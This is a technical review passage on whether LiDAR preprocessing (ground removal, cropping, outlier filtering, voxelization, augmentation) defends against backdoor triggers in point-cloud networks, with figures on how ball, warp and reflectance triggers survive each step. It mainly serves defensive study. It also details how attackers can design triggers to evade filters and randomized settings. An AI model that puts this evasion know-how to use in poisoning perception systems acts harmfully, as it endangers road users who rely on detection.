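Many points in a street scan lie on the road. Ground removal deletes them so that later steps have fewer points to process and can separate one object from the next. It selects points only by their height above an estimated ground surface, whereas outlier filters depend on the spacing between points. Ground removal can therefore delete a ball used as a trigger when it lies on the road but leave the same ball intact when a pedestrian carries it. Cropping also depends on position, deleting everything outside a chosen region.

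### How software finds the ground

The simplest way to remove the ground is with a height threshold. The scanner sits at a known height above the road, so the software can delete every point below a chosen level. This works only if the ground is flat. *GHySSeg* (Palos and García, 2026) describes early methods that either fitted a single plane to the ground or divided the scan into a grid and applied a height threshold in each cell.

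The usual way to fit the plane is random sample consensus, or RANSAC. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the steps:

1. Take the lower points in the scan as candidates.
2. Pick three candidates at random and calculate the plane through them. Discard it unless it is nearly horizontal.
3. Count the candidates that lie within a set tolerance of the plane.
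4. Repeat, and keep the plane with the highest count.
5. Label every point in the scan within the tolerance of that plane as ground.

The tolerance there is 0.4 meters. *An Efficient Probabilistic Solution to Mapping Errors in LiDAR-Camera Fusion* (2023) uses 0.2 meters and draws six points at a time instead of three. It assumes that a random point has a 20 percent chance of not being on the ground. A draw then contains only ground points 0.8⁶ = 26 percent of the time, and at least one of 20 draws does so 99.8 percent of the time.

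A trigger has little influence on a plane fitted to the whole scene. Even the 1,000 points that Parsons and Li insert make up only about 1 percent of a 100,000-point scan, and because they fill a sphere, no single plane passes close to most of them.

### Which pipelines remove the ground

Palos and García describe ground segmentation as the first stage of most LiDAR pipelines that don't use machine learning. Its output feeds mapping, obstacle detection and the search for drivable space. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *ACZ-GSeg* that vehicles and pedestrians normally touch the ground. Software that groups nearby points into objects could therefore merge two pedestrians into one object through the road points between them.

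*Zeus* (2020) describes a competition car whose software crops the scan to 40 meters ahead and 15 meters to each side, then removes the ground with RANSAC. It clusters the remaining points inside boxes from the camera image to find the position of each object. None of these steps involves learning, so a point cloud backdoor would need a separate network that processes the points afterwards.

PointPillars (Lang et al.) and SECOND (Yan et al.) don't remove the ground. Both crop the scan and then group its points into cells, and the crop keeps the road. In PointPillars, the typical car box is 1.5 meters high and centered 1 meter below the scanner, which puts the road about 1.75 meters below the scanner. Its crop extends to 3 meters below the scanner for cars and 2.5 meters for pedestrians and cyclists.

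A limited search found no experiment that applied ground removal to a backdoor trigger. Parsons and Li discuss several defenses without testing them, but ground removal is not among them. The conclusions about ground removal here are therefore based on geometric reasoning and are untested.

### Height above the fitted plane

With a tolerance of 0.2 meters, the filter deletes every point less than 0.2 meters from the ground plane. A ball 0.2 meters wide lying on a flat road doesn't rise above that limit, so the filter deletes the whole ball, whether it contains 32 points or 500. If a pedestrian carries the ball a meter above the road, the filter keeps all of the ball's points.

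A large trigger can rest on the road and still lose very little. For an evenly filled sphere of radius R on a flat road, the share of its volume within a tolerance t is

t²(3R − t)/(4R³), as long as t is no larger than 2R.

With R = 1 meter and t = 0.2 meters, this gives 0.04 × 2.8/4 = 2.8 percent. Parsons and Li's 1-meter sphere rests on the ground plane in this way, so ground removal would delete about 28 of its 1,000 points. They didn't measure this loss, and the estimate assumes that the points fill the sphere evenly.

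The same formula gives the losses for other sizes:

| Radius of a filled sphere on the road | Lost at 0.2 m tolerance | Lost at 0.4 m tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 m | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 m | 10% | 35% |
| 1 m | 2.8% | 10% |
| 2 m | 0.7% | 2.8% |

A scanner would receive returns only from the surface of a solid ball. The share of a sphere's surface below height t is t/(2R), so a solid ball trigger with a 1-meter radius would lose only about 10 percent of its surface at the smaller tolerance and 20 percent at the larger one. The pedestrian would also lose points, because the lowest 0.2 meters are about 12 percent of a person 1.73 meters tall.

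Trigger size also affected which error the detector made in Parsons and Li's tests. Triggers with a radius of 0.9 meters or less rarely produced a false car, and the smallest ones mostly made the detector miss the person without reporting a car. Ground removal would delete the smallest triggers if they rested on the road, so it might help against some triggers that hide people. But it would remove little of the 1-meter sphere, which produced false cars most often.

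Parsons and Li aren't consistent about placement, though. An appendix puts the trigger at the center of the victim's bounding box. For a pedestrian 1.73 meters tall, that is about 0.87 meters above the road, so a sphere with a 1-meter radius would extend 0.13 meters below the surface, where a scanner couldn't detect it. The appendix also shows a smaller trigger, with a radius of 0.2 meters, mounted on the back of a bicycle. Ground removal at the smaller tolerance would cut away half of this trigger's volume if it sat on the road, but probably none of it on the bicycle.

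### Slopes and curbs

RANSAC normally fits one plane to the whole scene, and Zhang and colleagues note that a single plane describes ramps and uneven roads poorly. If the plane matches a level stretch near the vehicle but the road ahead climbs at a 2 percent grade, the road is 0.6 meters above the plane after thirty meters of slope. A 0.2-meter ball on the road there is 0.6 to 0.8 meters above the plane, so the filter keeps both the ball and the road around it.

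If the road descends by 2 percent instead, the plane is 0.6 meters above the road after 30 meters. The result then depends on the rule:

| Position of the ball's center above the descending road | RANSAC, 0.2 m tolerance | Height threshold 0.2 m above the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m, on the road | Kept | Deleted |
| 0.6 m | Deleted | Deleted |
| 1.2 m | Kept | Kept |

RANSAC measures distance on both sides of the plane it fits, so it deletes a band between 0.4 and 0.8 meters above the road and keeps the points below that band. The height threshold deletes everything up to 0.8 meters, including much of a pedestrian's legs.

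A curb can keep ground removal from deleting a whole trigger. In a scan across a four-lane road, Palos and García found a step of roughly 0.1 meters at each curb. If the ground plane follows the road, a 0.2-meter ball on the sidewalk spans heights of 0.1 to 0.3 meters above it. A filter with a 0.2-meter tolerance deletes the sidewalk as ground but only the lower half of the ball. About 16 of 32 trigger points would remain, and far fewer were usually enough in tests by Xiang and colleagues. A tolerance of 0.4 meters would remove the whole ball, but also more points from real objects.

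*Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022) addresses the same weakness, but it aims to keep the road points rather than remove them. Fitting a plane doesn't fully separate the road from curbs, sidewalks and other low structures, so the software then groups neighboring points with similar surface direction and curvature.

Newer methods fit the ground piece by piece. *GeLiFiSH* (2026) starts with a coarse plane, adds local patches outward from the sensor, and compares each point with the surface beneath it. A patch fitted to the sidewalk would put the ball's lowest point back at height zero, so a 0.2-meter tolerance would remove the ball.

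However, a small patch contains fewer ground points, so the trigger has more influence over the fit. Zhang and colleagues warn that curbs, low obstacles and the undersides of vehicles can distort local fits and make software mistake objects for ground or ground for objects. A wide trigger could cause either error.

Published accuracy figures don't show whether ground removal deletes a small trigger. On SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, Zhang and colleagues' method found 96.24 percent of all ground points, and 99.12 percent of the points it labeled as ground were ground. A 32-point ball in a scan of 100,000 points is too small to noticeably change either figure.

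### Effects on later steps

Ground removal can help a trigger well above the road survive random sampling. Suppose ground removal deletes half of a 120,000-point scene, and random sampling then keeps 16,384 points. Each point left after ground removal has a 27 percent chance of being kept, compared with 13.7 percent without ground removal. The chance that sampling removes all of a five-point trigger falls from 48 to 20 percent.

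For a trigger close to the road, ground removal can make a later outlier filter more effective. A filled ball 0.3 meters wide would lose about 74 percent of its volume at a 0.2-meter tolerance, leaving about eight of 32 points. With k = 30, most of each remaining point's neighbors must then come from outside the trigger. Because the nearby road points are gone, those neighbors are farther away, and the outlier filter is more likely to delete the remaining trigger points. Running the outlier filter first would lose this advantage.

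### Cropping to a detection range

For pedestrians and cyclists, PointPillars crops the scan to 48 meters ahead and 20 meters to either side. This removes any trigger outside that range, but it normally removes the person next to the trigger too, unless the edge of the crop falls between them. As the vehicle approaches, both usually come into range, so cropping tends to delay the attack rather than prevent it.

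The upper limit, by contrast, doesn't move closer as the vehicle approaches. It is 0.5 meters above the scanner, or about 2.25 meters above a flat road. The crop would delete a trigger held above that height but keep the pedestrian. The top of the 1-meter-radius sphere is 2 meters high when the sphere rests on the road, so the crop would keep it.

A defender can't shorten the range freely, because the vehicle needs time to react. *Zeus* uses a range of 40 meters partly so that the car can stop from 40 kilometers per hour while decelerating at 2 meters per second squared. Braking alone takes about 31 meters at that rate.

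### Cropping to one object

A classifier usually receives only the points inside an object's bounding box. Xiang and colleagues therefore needed a position that the network would learn easily but was close enough to the object to fall inside the box. Using the stand-in model, they chose the position closest to the objects, on average, at which one extra point raised the probability of the attacker's class by at least a set amount ε.

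A larger ε moved the cluster farther from the object and generally raised the attack's success rate. Xiang and colleagues explain that these positions make the poisoned samples more similar to the attacker's class according to the stand-in model, so the victim network learns the association more easily. But a cluster too far away may fall outside the box and never reach the classifier.

In tests of six values of ε from 0.005 to 0.2 on the chair-to-toilet attack, the smallest value put the cluster very close to the chairs, and the attack still succeeded on 89 percent of inputs. The success rate in the main experiments, at the usual ε of 0.02, was 94 percent. At least for this pair of classes, an attacker could therefore reduce the risk that cropping removes the cluster while only slightly lowering the success rate.

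Xiang and colleagues measured how distance affected learning, but not how often a crop box excluded the trigger cluster. ModelNet has no scene to crop, and on KITTI they inserted the trigger after cutting out the objects, so the crop couldn't remove it.

The typical pedestrian box in PointPillars measures 0.6 by 0.8 meters from above. Along the longer side, a ball 0.2 meters across is entirely inside the box if its center is within 0.3 meters of the middle, and entirely outside if its center is more than 0.5 meters away. A ball held at arm's length could easily fall outside.

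Cropping to the same box would remove much more of Parsons and Li's trigger than ground removal would. If the 1-meter sphere rests on the road and is centered on the pedestrian, about 19 percent of its volume lies inside the box. Cropping would delete roughly 810 of the trigger's 1,000 points and leave the other 190 mixed with the pedestrian's own. PointPillars and SECOND don't crop this way before their learned layers.

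The effect of cropping also depends on where the box comes from. In training, a human annotator usually draws it and may or may not include a ball that a pedestrian is carrying, but after deployment, software has to draw it. As with an outlier filter, leaving out the ball in training can keep the network from learning the backdoor, while leaving it out only at deployment stops the attack on that input but doesn't remove the backdoor.

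A pipeline that clusters points by distance can also separate the ball from the person. If the gap between them is wider than the clustering distance, the ball becomes a separate object and the classifier doesn't receive it with the pedestrian's points. Ground removal makes this more likely when the ball is near the road, because it deletes the points that could have connected the two.

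## Triggers that add no points

Ground removal, cropping, sampling and outlier removal all delete points, so they stop a trigger only if the deleted points carried it. A deformation trigger has no separate points to delete. If a warp moves all 1,024 points of an object and a filter then deletes 100, the other 924 still trace the warped shape. A reflectance trigger leaves every point in place and changes only the intensity values.

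Sampling has little effect on a warp for the same reason. Keeping half the points leaves about 16 points of a 32-point cluster, but about 512 of a warped 1,024-point object. When Gao and colleagues used random sampling in training, the success rate of their deformation trigger on ModelNet10 fell only from 98.1 to 96.7 percent. With DUP-Net, which would add its new points along the warped surface, the rate was 98.3 percent.

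### Warping an object around several anchors

Gao and colleagues use a method called the weighted local transformation, which has three steps:

1. Choose 16 anchor points on the object by farthest-point sampling.
2. For each anchor, copy the whole cloud, then rotate the copy by 5 degrees around each of the three axes and enlarge it by a factor of five, holding the anchor still.
3. For each original point, average its 16 new positions, giving more weight to copies whose anchors are near it.

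The weight of an anchor a for a point x is proportional to exp(−‖x − a‖²/(2h²)), where h controls how quickly the anchor's influence fades with distance. The paper sets h to 0.5 for objects that fit in a ball of radius one.

These steps reduce to a single formula. Let R be the rotation, s the enlargement, and c(x) the weighted average of the anchors as calculated for the point x. The point's new position is

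x′ = c(x) + sR(x − c(x)).

The transformation rotates and stretches each point around its own center, which shifts gradually from one part of the object to the next. *iBA* describes the same attack with normalization after the warp, which would cancel most of the fivefold enlargement but leave the uneven part of the change.

As h becomes very large, the anchors' weights become equal, so every point has the same center and the formula describes an ordinary rotation and enlargement of the whole object. Gao and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell as they increased h. They explain that the poisoned objects became more similar to clean ones.

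The warp creates no outliers because neighboring points have nearly the same center and so move together. The distances between neighbors, which an outlier filter uses to set its threshold, change gradually across the object. With outlier removal in training, the success rate was 97.2 percent, less than one percentage point lower than without it.

Ordinary augmentation also has trouble reproducing the warp. Rotation, scaling and shifting transform every point in the same way, so the straight edge of a table stays straight, whereas the weighted local transformation bends it. The rotation-range experiment suggested that augmentation defeats a trigger by producing correctly labeled objects that look triggered. Because these operations neither bend a clean table nor straighten a poisoned one, the network can still treat the bend as a sign of the attacker's class.

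Gao and colleagues tested outlier removal combined with rotation of up to 20 degrees on four networks and three datasets. The success rate stayed above 80 percent in every case except PointCNN on ModelNet10, where it was 73.3 percent.

### Adding one step after another

Heavier preprocessing weakened the warp. Gao and colleagues added seven steps to training one at a time, using PointNet++ on ModelNet10. Ning and colleagues later ran a similar series with PointNet on KITTI objects, and included the deformation from *iBA* under its earlier name, MirrorAttack. Each row in the table includes the steps from all the rows above it.

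| Step added in training | Weighted local transformation, ModelNet10 | Weighted local transformation, KITTI | *iBA* deformation, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 74.26% | 86.05% |
| Outlier removal | 97.2% | 70.81% | 75.36% |
| Rotation of up to 20 degrees around one axis | 96.6% | 70.69% | 75.90% |
| Rotation of up to 360 degrees around all axes | 72.4% | 50.31% | 11.07% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1.5 | 63.1% | 50.78% | 12.27% |
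| Small shifts | 60.4% | 46.60% | 12.86% |
| Random deletion of points | 52.1% | 39.70% | 10.72% |
| Jitter, a small random movement of each point | 47.5% | 21.56% | 3.82% |

The deletion step removed up to 20 percent of the points in the ModelNet10 series and up to 50 percent in the KITTI series.

After all seven preprocessing steps, the weighted local transformation still worked on nearly half of the triggered ModelNet10 objects, while the ball and the 10-degree rotation each worked on about 9 percent. The transformation therefore resists preprocessing better than the older triggers, but the full series of steps removed about half of its effect on ModelNet10 and more than two-thirds on KITTI.

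### Why rotation around all axes does the most damage

On ModelNet10, the largest drop, from 96.6 to 72.4 percent, came with rotation around all three axes. This may be because the warp turns the whole object by several degrees as well as bending it. In the formula, the same rotation R applies everywhere on the object, and its three 5-degree turns combine into one turn of about 9 degrees around a diagonal axis.

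Random rotation around one axis rarely reproduces a diagonal turn, but rotation around all three axes can. With three-axis rotation, clean training objects would show the same turn with their correct labels, and only the bend would still indicate the attacker's class. Gao and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but tests by two other teams fit it. In *iBA*, rotation of up to 10 degrees lowered the warp's success rate from 81.6 percent to 78.7 percent with one axis and to 53.8 percent with three. Feng and colleagues measured a smaller drop, from 98.26 percent to 97.69 percent with one axis and to 92.79 percent with three.

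Full rotation also makes the ordinary task harder. In the ModelNet10 series, clean accuracy fell from 92.4 to 89.9 percent at the same step, so the network may have become worse at detecting subtle differences in shape. Repeating the test with a warp that stretches the object without rotating it would help separate the two explanations, because that version should lose much less if the diagonal turn is responsible.

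The later drops on ModelNet10 are harder to interpret. Scaling lowered the success rate by 9.3 points in the series, but the rate rose slightly, to 99.47 percent, when Feng and colleagues used scaling alone. The effect may depend on the combination of steps, or some of it may come from variation between training runs.

### A warp needs more poisoned samples than a ball

The three teams that tested the weighted local transformation on ModelNet10 poisoned different shares of the training set. Without preprocessing, their success rates were:

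| Source | Share poisoned | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10% | 97.0% | 98.6% |
| Ning and colleagues | 5% | 92.83% | 90.44% |
| *iBA* | 2% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Other settings also differed, but the order is the same for both networks. Gao and colleagues found the same trend when they varied only the poisoned share. The ball trigger succeeded on 100 percent of inputs in all six cases.

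A preprocessing step can spoil a trigger in some poisoned samples and leave it intact in others, which gives the network fewer usable examples to learn from. The ball trigger is easier to remove than the warp, but it is also easier to learn, so it may still work if it survives in only a few samples. The warp starts to lose strength after far fewer samples are spoiled.

### Reconstruction errors as a trigger

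*iBA* deforms an object with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an object into a short code, here 512 numbers, and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds the object by folding a flat grid of 32 by 32 points into shape. The result is recognizable but slightly distorted, with faint grid-like textures, and these errors are the trigger. Every point in the poisoned object is new, so an outlier filter has no added group to separate from the original points.

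On ModelNet10 with DGCNN, this trigger succeeded on 99.5 percent of inputs without preprocessing. The success rate stayed between 98.9 and 100 percent when *iBA* applied seven common preprocessing steps one at a time. Two heavier operations lowered it more, DUP-Net to 89.7 percent and a filter that smooths away fine detail to 88.3 percent.

These results conflict with the KITTI series, where the rate for the same kind of trigger fell to 3.82 percent by the end. About four-fifths of that drop came with full rotation, which lowered the rate from 75.90 to 11.07 percent. *iBA* used a much milder test, with rotations of at most 10 degrees. It also applied each step alone and used computer-aided-design models instead of real scans.

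The choice of network probably matters too. Even without preprocessing, the trigger succeeded on only 81.3 percent of ModelNet10 inputs with PointNet. *iBA* attributes this to PointNet's weaker response to fine geometric detail. PointNet processes each point separately before pooling, so it has difficulty detecting a texture made of small differences between neighboring points. If training objects also appear in every orientation, the texture does too, which makes detection even harder. The coverage argument doesn't apply here, because rotating a clean object doesn't give it a grid-like texture.

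### Small changes in complex regions

Feng and colleagues confine their deformation to parts of the object where people are less likely to notice it. They pick 32 centers on the object, group each with its nearest neighbors into a patch of 32 points, and score the patches by how unevenly the surface curves. They then add the trigger to the 16 highest-scoring patches. In each patch, they convert the point positions into components that range from coarse shape to fine detail, add a learned change to those components, and convert the result back into positions. On an airplane, for example, this changes the more intricate parts and leaves the smooth body as it was.

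The attack succeeded on 97.97 percent of inputs against PointNet++ trained on ModelNet40 without augmentation. When training used one of six kinds of augmentation, the success rate ranged from 95.01 to 98.26 percent and was lowest with jitter. Outlier removal at deployment significantly reduced the success rate only for the ball trigger.

When Feng and colleagues altered only eight patches in the test objects instead of 16, the trigger still had an average success rate of 83.35 percent across four networks. Cropping out some of the altered patches might therefore leave enough to activate the backdoor.

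This is weaker evidence of survival than the cumulative series. The rotations again reached only 10 degrees, and no test combined the steps. The attacker also controls training and alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the network. If the augmentation was active during that process, the trigger could have adapted to it. An attacker who only contributes data can't arrange this.

### Shifting the reflectance of some points

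Ning and colleagues added a constant to the intensity of some of an object's points and clipped any value that left the normal range. They chose the points by farthest-point sampling, which spreads them over the object, but choosing them at random worked almost as well. They selected the constant with an automated search on a stand-in model, balancing the attack's success against the size of the shift. The search was mostly a refinement, since most of 50 randomly chosen shifts also worked.

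The network can learn such a trigger because the distribution of intensity values in KITTI already differs between classes, which makes intensity useful for classification. The trigger gives an object an unusual intensity distribution, which the network learns to associate with the attacker's class. Shifting the intensity of about 100 points was enough for a success rate of roughly 80 percent.

In the KITTI series with PointNet, the reflectance trigger succeeded on 99.57 percent of inputs when training included all seven steps, compared with 21.56 percent for the weighted local transformation and 4.47 percent for the ball. The reflectance trigger's success rate stayed at or above its starting value of 98.68 percent at every stage.

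The comparison is one-sided because none of the seven steps changes intensity. Rotation, scaling, shifting and jitter change x, y and z. Outlier removal uses distances calculated from those coordinates, and ground removal would use heights. Any point that remains keeps its altered intensity, and random deletion barely changes the share of points with altered intensity. The result confirms that geometric preprocessing misses this trigger, but it doesn't measure how well the trigger withstands steps that act on intensity.

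The result may not carry over to the surface normals that the team used on ModelNet either. Rotating an object doesn't change an intensity shift, but normals are directions and should rotate with the object, so the attacker's shift would point in a different direction in each training sample.

### Steps that do change reflectance

Some pipelines might center intensity by subtracting each cloud's average. If the attacker adds an amount b to every point's intensity, centering removes the shift. If the attacker adds b to only half the points, the average rises by b/2. After centering, the shifted points are b/2 higher than they would otherwise be and the rest are b/2 lower. The shift of b between the two groups remains, so the network could still learn it.

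Averaging within a voxel reduces that difference. If the attacker raises the intensity of m of a cell's n points by b, the cell's average intensity rises by (m/n)b. Suppose intensity runs from 0 to 1 and b is 0.2. In a cell of eight points, the average rises by 0.025 if one point is shifted, by 0.1 if four are, and by the full 0.2 if all eight are.

Averaging should therefore weaken a sparse shift much more than a dense one. If the attacker shifts 100 of 1,024 points and the cells contain similar numbers of points, the averaged point in a typical cell rises by about 0.02, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With 800 shifted points, it rises by about 0.16. Averaging doesn't move a point that is alone in its cell, so it would do little on a distant object with widely spaced points.

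The type of grid also matters. A filter that keeps one original point per cell leaves some points with the full shift. PointPillars feeds each point's reflectance into its encoder and then takes the largest value of each feature, so a single shifted point can still determine some of those values. The versions of SECOND that average the points in each voxel would dilute the shift before the first learned layer.

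A trigger that changes only intensity can't work on a network that doesn't take intensity as input. Once the pipeline drops the intensity column, the triggered cloud is identical to the clean one, so the network must give both the same output. For the same reason, it can't learn the backdoor in training. The poisoned samples would still have the wrong labels, so they could lower clean accuracy, as they do when a filter deletes a ball.

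### Triggers modeled on real materials

A constant intensity shift on scattered points is easy to create in a data file but hard to reproduce on a real surface. The intensity of a laser return depends on the material, the angle of the surface and the distance to the scanner. A real patch of material would also change neighboring points together, rather than points scattered across the whole object.

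Chaturvedi and colleagues try to close this gap in *MOBA*, which attacks object detectors so that they miss a vehicle or draw the wrong box around it. They model both mirror-like and matte reflection, and favor matte materials because these scatter laser light in many directions and give a steadier return as the scanner moves. A mirror-like surface sends most of the light in one direction, so its return is strong only at certain angles. They average the modeled reflection over many angles to give the digital trigger a realistic intensity, and scale the trigger with distance so that its points have a plausible density.

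The reported success rate was 93.50 percent in an evaluation with LiDAR and camera data recorded outdoors. This result is better evidence that a reflectance pattern can work in the physical world than a test that shifts the intensity of existing KITTI points.

*MOBA* only partly fits this category, because its digital version appears to be a patch with points of its own. An outlier filter would still have little to detect if the patch lay flat against a vehicle, since the vehicle's own points would be right beside it.

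A solid patch should also withstand voxel averaging better than scattered points do. Where the patch covers an entire cell, every point in that cell has the altered intensity, so the average does too. Only cells at the patch's edge mix altered and ordinary points. The dilution calculated above applies mainly to the scattered trigger that Ning and colleagues tested, and would offer much less protection against a patch of real material.

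### How large a voxel would erase a warp?

A deformation changes an occupancy grid only if it moves points into different cells. A point that moves a distance δ along one axis crosses a cell boundary with probability δ/v if the cell width v is larger than δ, and always crosses one otherwise.

*iBA* gives a rough idea of δ. It reports an average Hausdorff distance of about 0.14 on ModelNet10 for both its own trigger and the weighted local transformation, with objects that fit in a cube two units long on each side. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point in one cloud and the nearest point in the other. For a pedestrian 1.73 meters tall who fills the height of the cube, 0.14 is about 12 centimeters. Most gaps are smaller, so the table also includes an illustrative movement of 4 centimeters.

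| Cell width | Points that change cells after a 4 cm move | After a 12 cm move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 80% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 40% | 100% |
| 16 cm | 25% | 75% |
| 20 cm | 20% | 60% |
| 50 cm | 8% | 24% |
| 100 cm | 4% | 12% |

The deformation fades gradually as the cells grow. Cells of 50 centimeters would hide most of it, but they would also lose most of a pedestrian's shape, because the typical pedestrian box in PointPillars covers less ground than two such cells. An attacker could also use a stronger warp. Gao and colleagues reached success rates above 99 percent by increasing the rotation and enlargement, but this made the distortion more visible.

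Learned encoders like the one in PointPillars make erasure less likely still, because they also respond to movement inside a cell.

A grid filter that averages positions would weaken some deformations more than others. The weighted local transformation moves neighboring points in nearly the same direction, so the average in each cell moves with them and the warp remains. The fine textures in *iBA* and the small changes used by Feng and colleagues can move neighbors in different directions, and averaging would partly cancel those movements. If the movements were independent, averaging four points would halve their typical size. A grid filter might therefore weaken the subtler triggers most.

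The published classifier experiments don't test these predictions. Gao and colleagues attacked four networks, *iBA* five, Ning and colleagues six and Feng and colleagues four. All of these networks, including the newer transformer designs, process points directly rather than sorting them into voxels. In most of these tests, each object also had 1,024 points, enough to trace a slight bend. A distant pedestrian may return only a few dozen points, and a warp of a few centimeters could be lost in the gaps between them even before preprocessing.

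## Whether preprocessing can serve as a defense

Most pipelines already include some preprocessing, so using it as a defense takes little extra effort. But relying on it requires four assumptions that are each only partly true: that preprocessing removes the trigger, that the attacker can't design around the preprocessing, that ordinary detection stays good enough, and that results from single objects hold in street scenes.

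### The case for relying on it

Filtering requires no knowledge of the network, the trigger or the attacker's class. Applying it to the training data can keep the network from learning the backdoor at all. Preprocessing works very well against the simplest triggers. Outlier removal with 30 neighbors almost eliminated the ball attack on KITTI objects, and random rotations over a wide range almost eliminated the rotation attack.

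Filters are also useful when there is no attacker. In *PointCVaR*, Li and colleagues added random stray points to ModelNet40 objects, and PointNet's accuracy fell to 5.4 percent. Statistical outlier removal raised it to 72.3 percent, and a fixed-radius filter raised it to 82.1 percent. An engineer might want such a filter for handling noise alone, and any protection against backdoors would be an added benefit.

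### Triggers that a filter can't reach

A filter can only remove triggers that affect what it measures. Outlier removal measures the spacing between points, so it misses a smooth warp or a change in reflectance. A defender can partly overcome this by combining several operations. On KITTI objects, seven steps together cut the success rate of the weighted local transformation attack by more than two-thirds.

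In those tests by Ning and colleagues, the same steps did nothing against the reflectance trigger and lowered clean accuracy with this trigger from 86.50 to 80.41 percent. Most of the drop came when they added full rotation around all axes. A step that acts on reflectance might help, but the defender would have to think of that channel before the attacker used it.

Partial protection still has some value. If a filter removes small ball-shaped triggers, the attacker has to use something like a warp, which usually needs more poisoned samples.

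### When the attacker knows the pipeline

Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Preprocessing does badly by this standard because popular toolkits publish their default settings.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) measured how much an attacker's knowledge of the defense matters for adversarial examples. The attack used calculations on the detector to find the most harmful directions in which to move points in KITTI scenes, by up to 10 centimeters. One set of tests applied the defense after the attacker had finished, while the other let the attacker include the defense in the calculations.

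The table shows the share of normal mean average precision that a detector kept under attack. The averages cover eight detectors, and those for the informed attacker are calculated from the individual results.

| Defense | Average, attacker unaware | Average, attacker informed | PointPillars, attacker unaware | PointPillars, attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 47.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
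| Rotation | 59.9% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 7.7% |
| Flipping | 57.4% | 47.1% | 41.7% | 8.6% |
| Scaling | 54.1% | 47.5% | 52.1% | 7.7% |
| Random sampling | 51.7% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Random noise | 48.5% | 45.9% | 14.1% | 6.8% |
| Neighbor-based outlier removal | 47.8% | 44.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% |

Rotation helped most against the unaware attacker, especially on PointPillars, but almost all of the benefit disappeared once the attacker knew about the rotation. Parsons and Li cite this study when they argue that cleaning the input is unlikely to stop their attack.

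These numbers don't transfer directly to backdoors. The attacker in the study had full access to the detector and could recalculate the movements for every scene, which someone who only contributes training data can't do. But if the trainer also preprocesses the poisoned samples, the network learns whatever is left of the trigger, so a poisoning attacker doesn't have to calculate the effect of preprocessing precisely. The attacker may not need to know the exact preprocessing settings either. Xiang and colleagues matched the density of their clusters using four neighbors, and the clusters passed a filter that used two.

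### Secret and random settings

Keeping the settings secret would help a defender against an attacker who designs a trigger for one particular filter. But the range of sensible settings is limited, because a filter that is too strict damages ordinary objects. The attacker can design for the strictest plausible setting, or choose a warp or reflectance trigger, for which the number of neighbors hardly matters.

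The defender could also draw new settings at random for each cloud. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* tested a simple form of this by adding random noise to the points. The informed attacker averaged the calculations over many random draws so that the attack worked against typical noise, not just one sample. Under this attack, the detectors kept slightly less of their precision than they did with no defense.

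Suppose a one-sided outlier filter draws its neighbor count k at random from 2 to 50 for each cloud, and a cluster trigger still has 16 tightly packed points after sampling. For k up to 15, which is 14 of the 49 possible values, a trigger point's nearest neighbors can all be in the cluster, so the filter keeps the point. Even if every larger k deleted the cluster, about 29 percent of poisoned samples would keep their trigger. With 15 poisoned samples, about four would still work, fewer than the eight that were enough for Xiang and colleagues. With 50, about 14 would.

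With random filter settings, the trigger would have a 97 percent chance of surviving in at least one of ten scans at deployment. Under the same assumptions, a filter with k fixed at 30 would remove the trigger cluster every time. Randomization makes the filter harder to predict, but the trigger can survive whenever the chosen setting is too lenient.

Random augmentation during training, by contrast, doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker who knows that training covers every rotation angle still can't use a 10-degree rotation as a trigger and has to find another kind.

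### The cost to distant pedestrians

Strong filtering can also remove the points a detector needs to find people. Parsons and Li argue that outlier removal and downsampling would reduce the already few returns from distant pedestrians and cyclists, but they didn't measure the loss.

Outlier filtering could remove points from distant pedestrians, because the number of returns from an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A pedestrian who returns 400 points at 10 meters would return about 25 at 40 meters. If the filter checks each point's 30 nearest neighbors (k = 30), at most 24 of them can be on the pedestrian, and at least six must come from somewhere else. A small trigger ball is exposed for the same reason. Nearby road points might keep the filter from removing the feet and lower legs, but the head and shoulders would be more exposed. A fixed-radius filter that requires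 50 neighbors could delete the whole person.

*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* gives indirect evidence of the harm that filters do. One of its attacks deleted the 2 percent of points in each scene that mattered most to the detector. This attack added no false points for a filter to remove, so any further loss of precision after filtering is a rough measure of that harm. Outlier removal lowered the average share of precision kept from 62.3 to 60.8 percent, and SECOND's share from 67.9 to 64.7 percent. Random sampling lowered the average by only 0.3 percentage points.

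These losses are modest, but the scenes were already damaged, and an overall average can hide a larger loss among distant pedestrians. The attack also shows that deleting very few points can do great harm if those points are important. An outlier filter doesn't look for important points, but it tends to remove isolated ones, which are more common far from the scanner. Running the filter on clean scenes and reporting missed pedestrians by distance would give a more useful estimate.

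A defender could loosen the filter's threshold with distance to allow for the wider spacing of points farther away. This should keep more pedestrians in the scan, but it would also keep more triggers at the same distance, since their points would be just as widely spaced.

### From single objects to street scenes

Almost all the experiments in which filters worked against backdoors used classifiers that receive one object at a time. Parsons and Li discuss defenses for detectors at some length but leave the experiments to future work. They mainly argue that existing filters were designed for clouds of a few thousand points, and that many backdoor defenses require one label per input, whereas a detector returns a varying number of boxes. These are good reasons to doubt that the classifier results apply to detectors, but they don't establish that the defenses would fail.

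They also consider a defense aimed at their own trigger. They expect a physical version to return extremely strong reflections, so a data curator could search for small groups of points with the highest possible intensity near cars. They reject the idea because reflective traffic signs look similar and would cause too many false alarms. That seems plausible, but they didn't count the false alarms. They also gave the points in their simulated trigger random intensities between 0.5 and 1, not the consistently high intensities they expect from a physical one.

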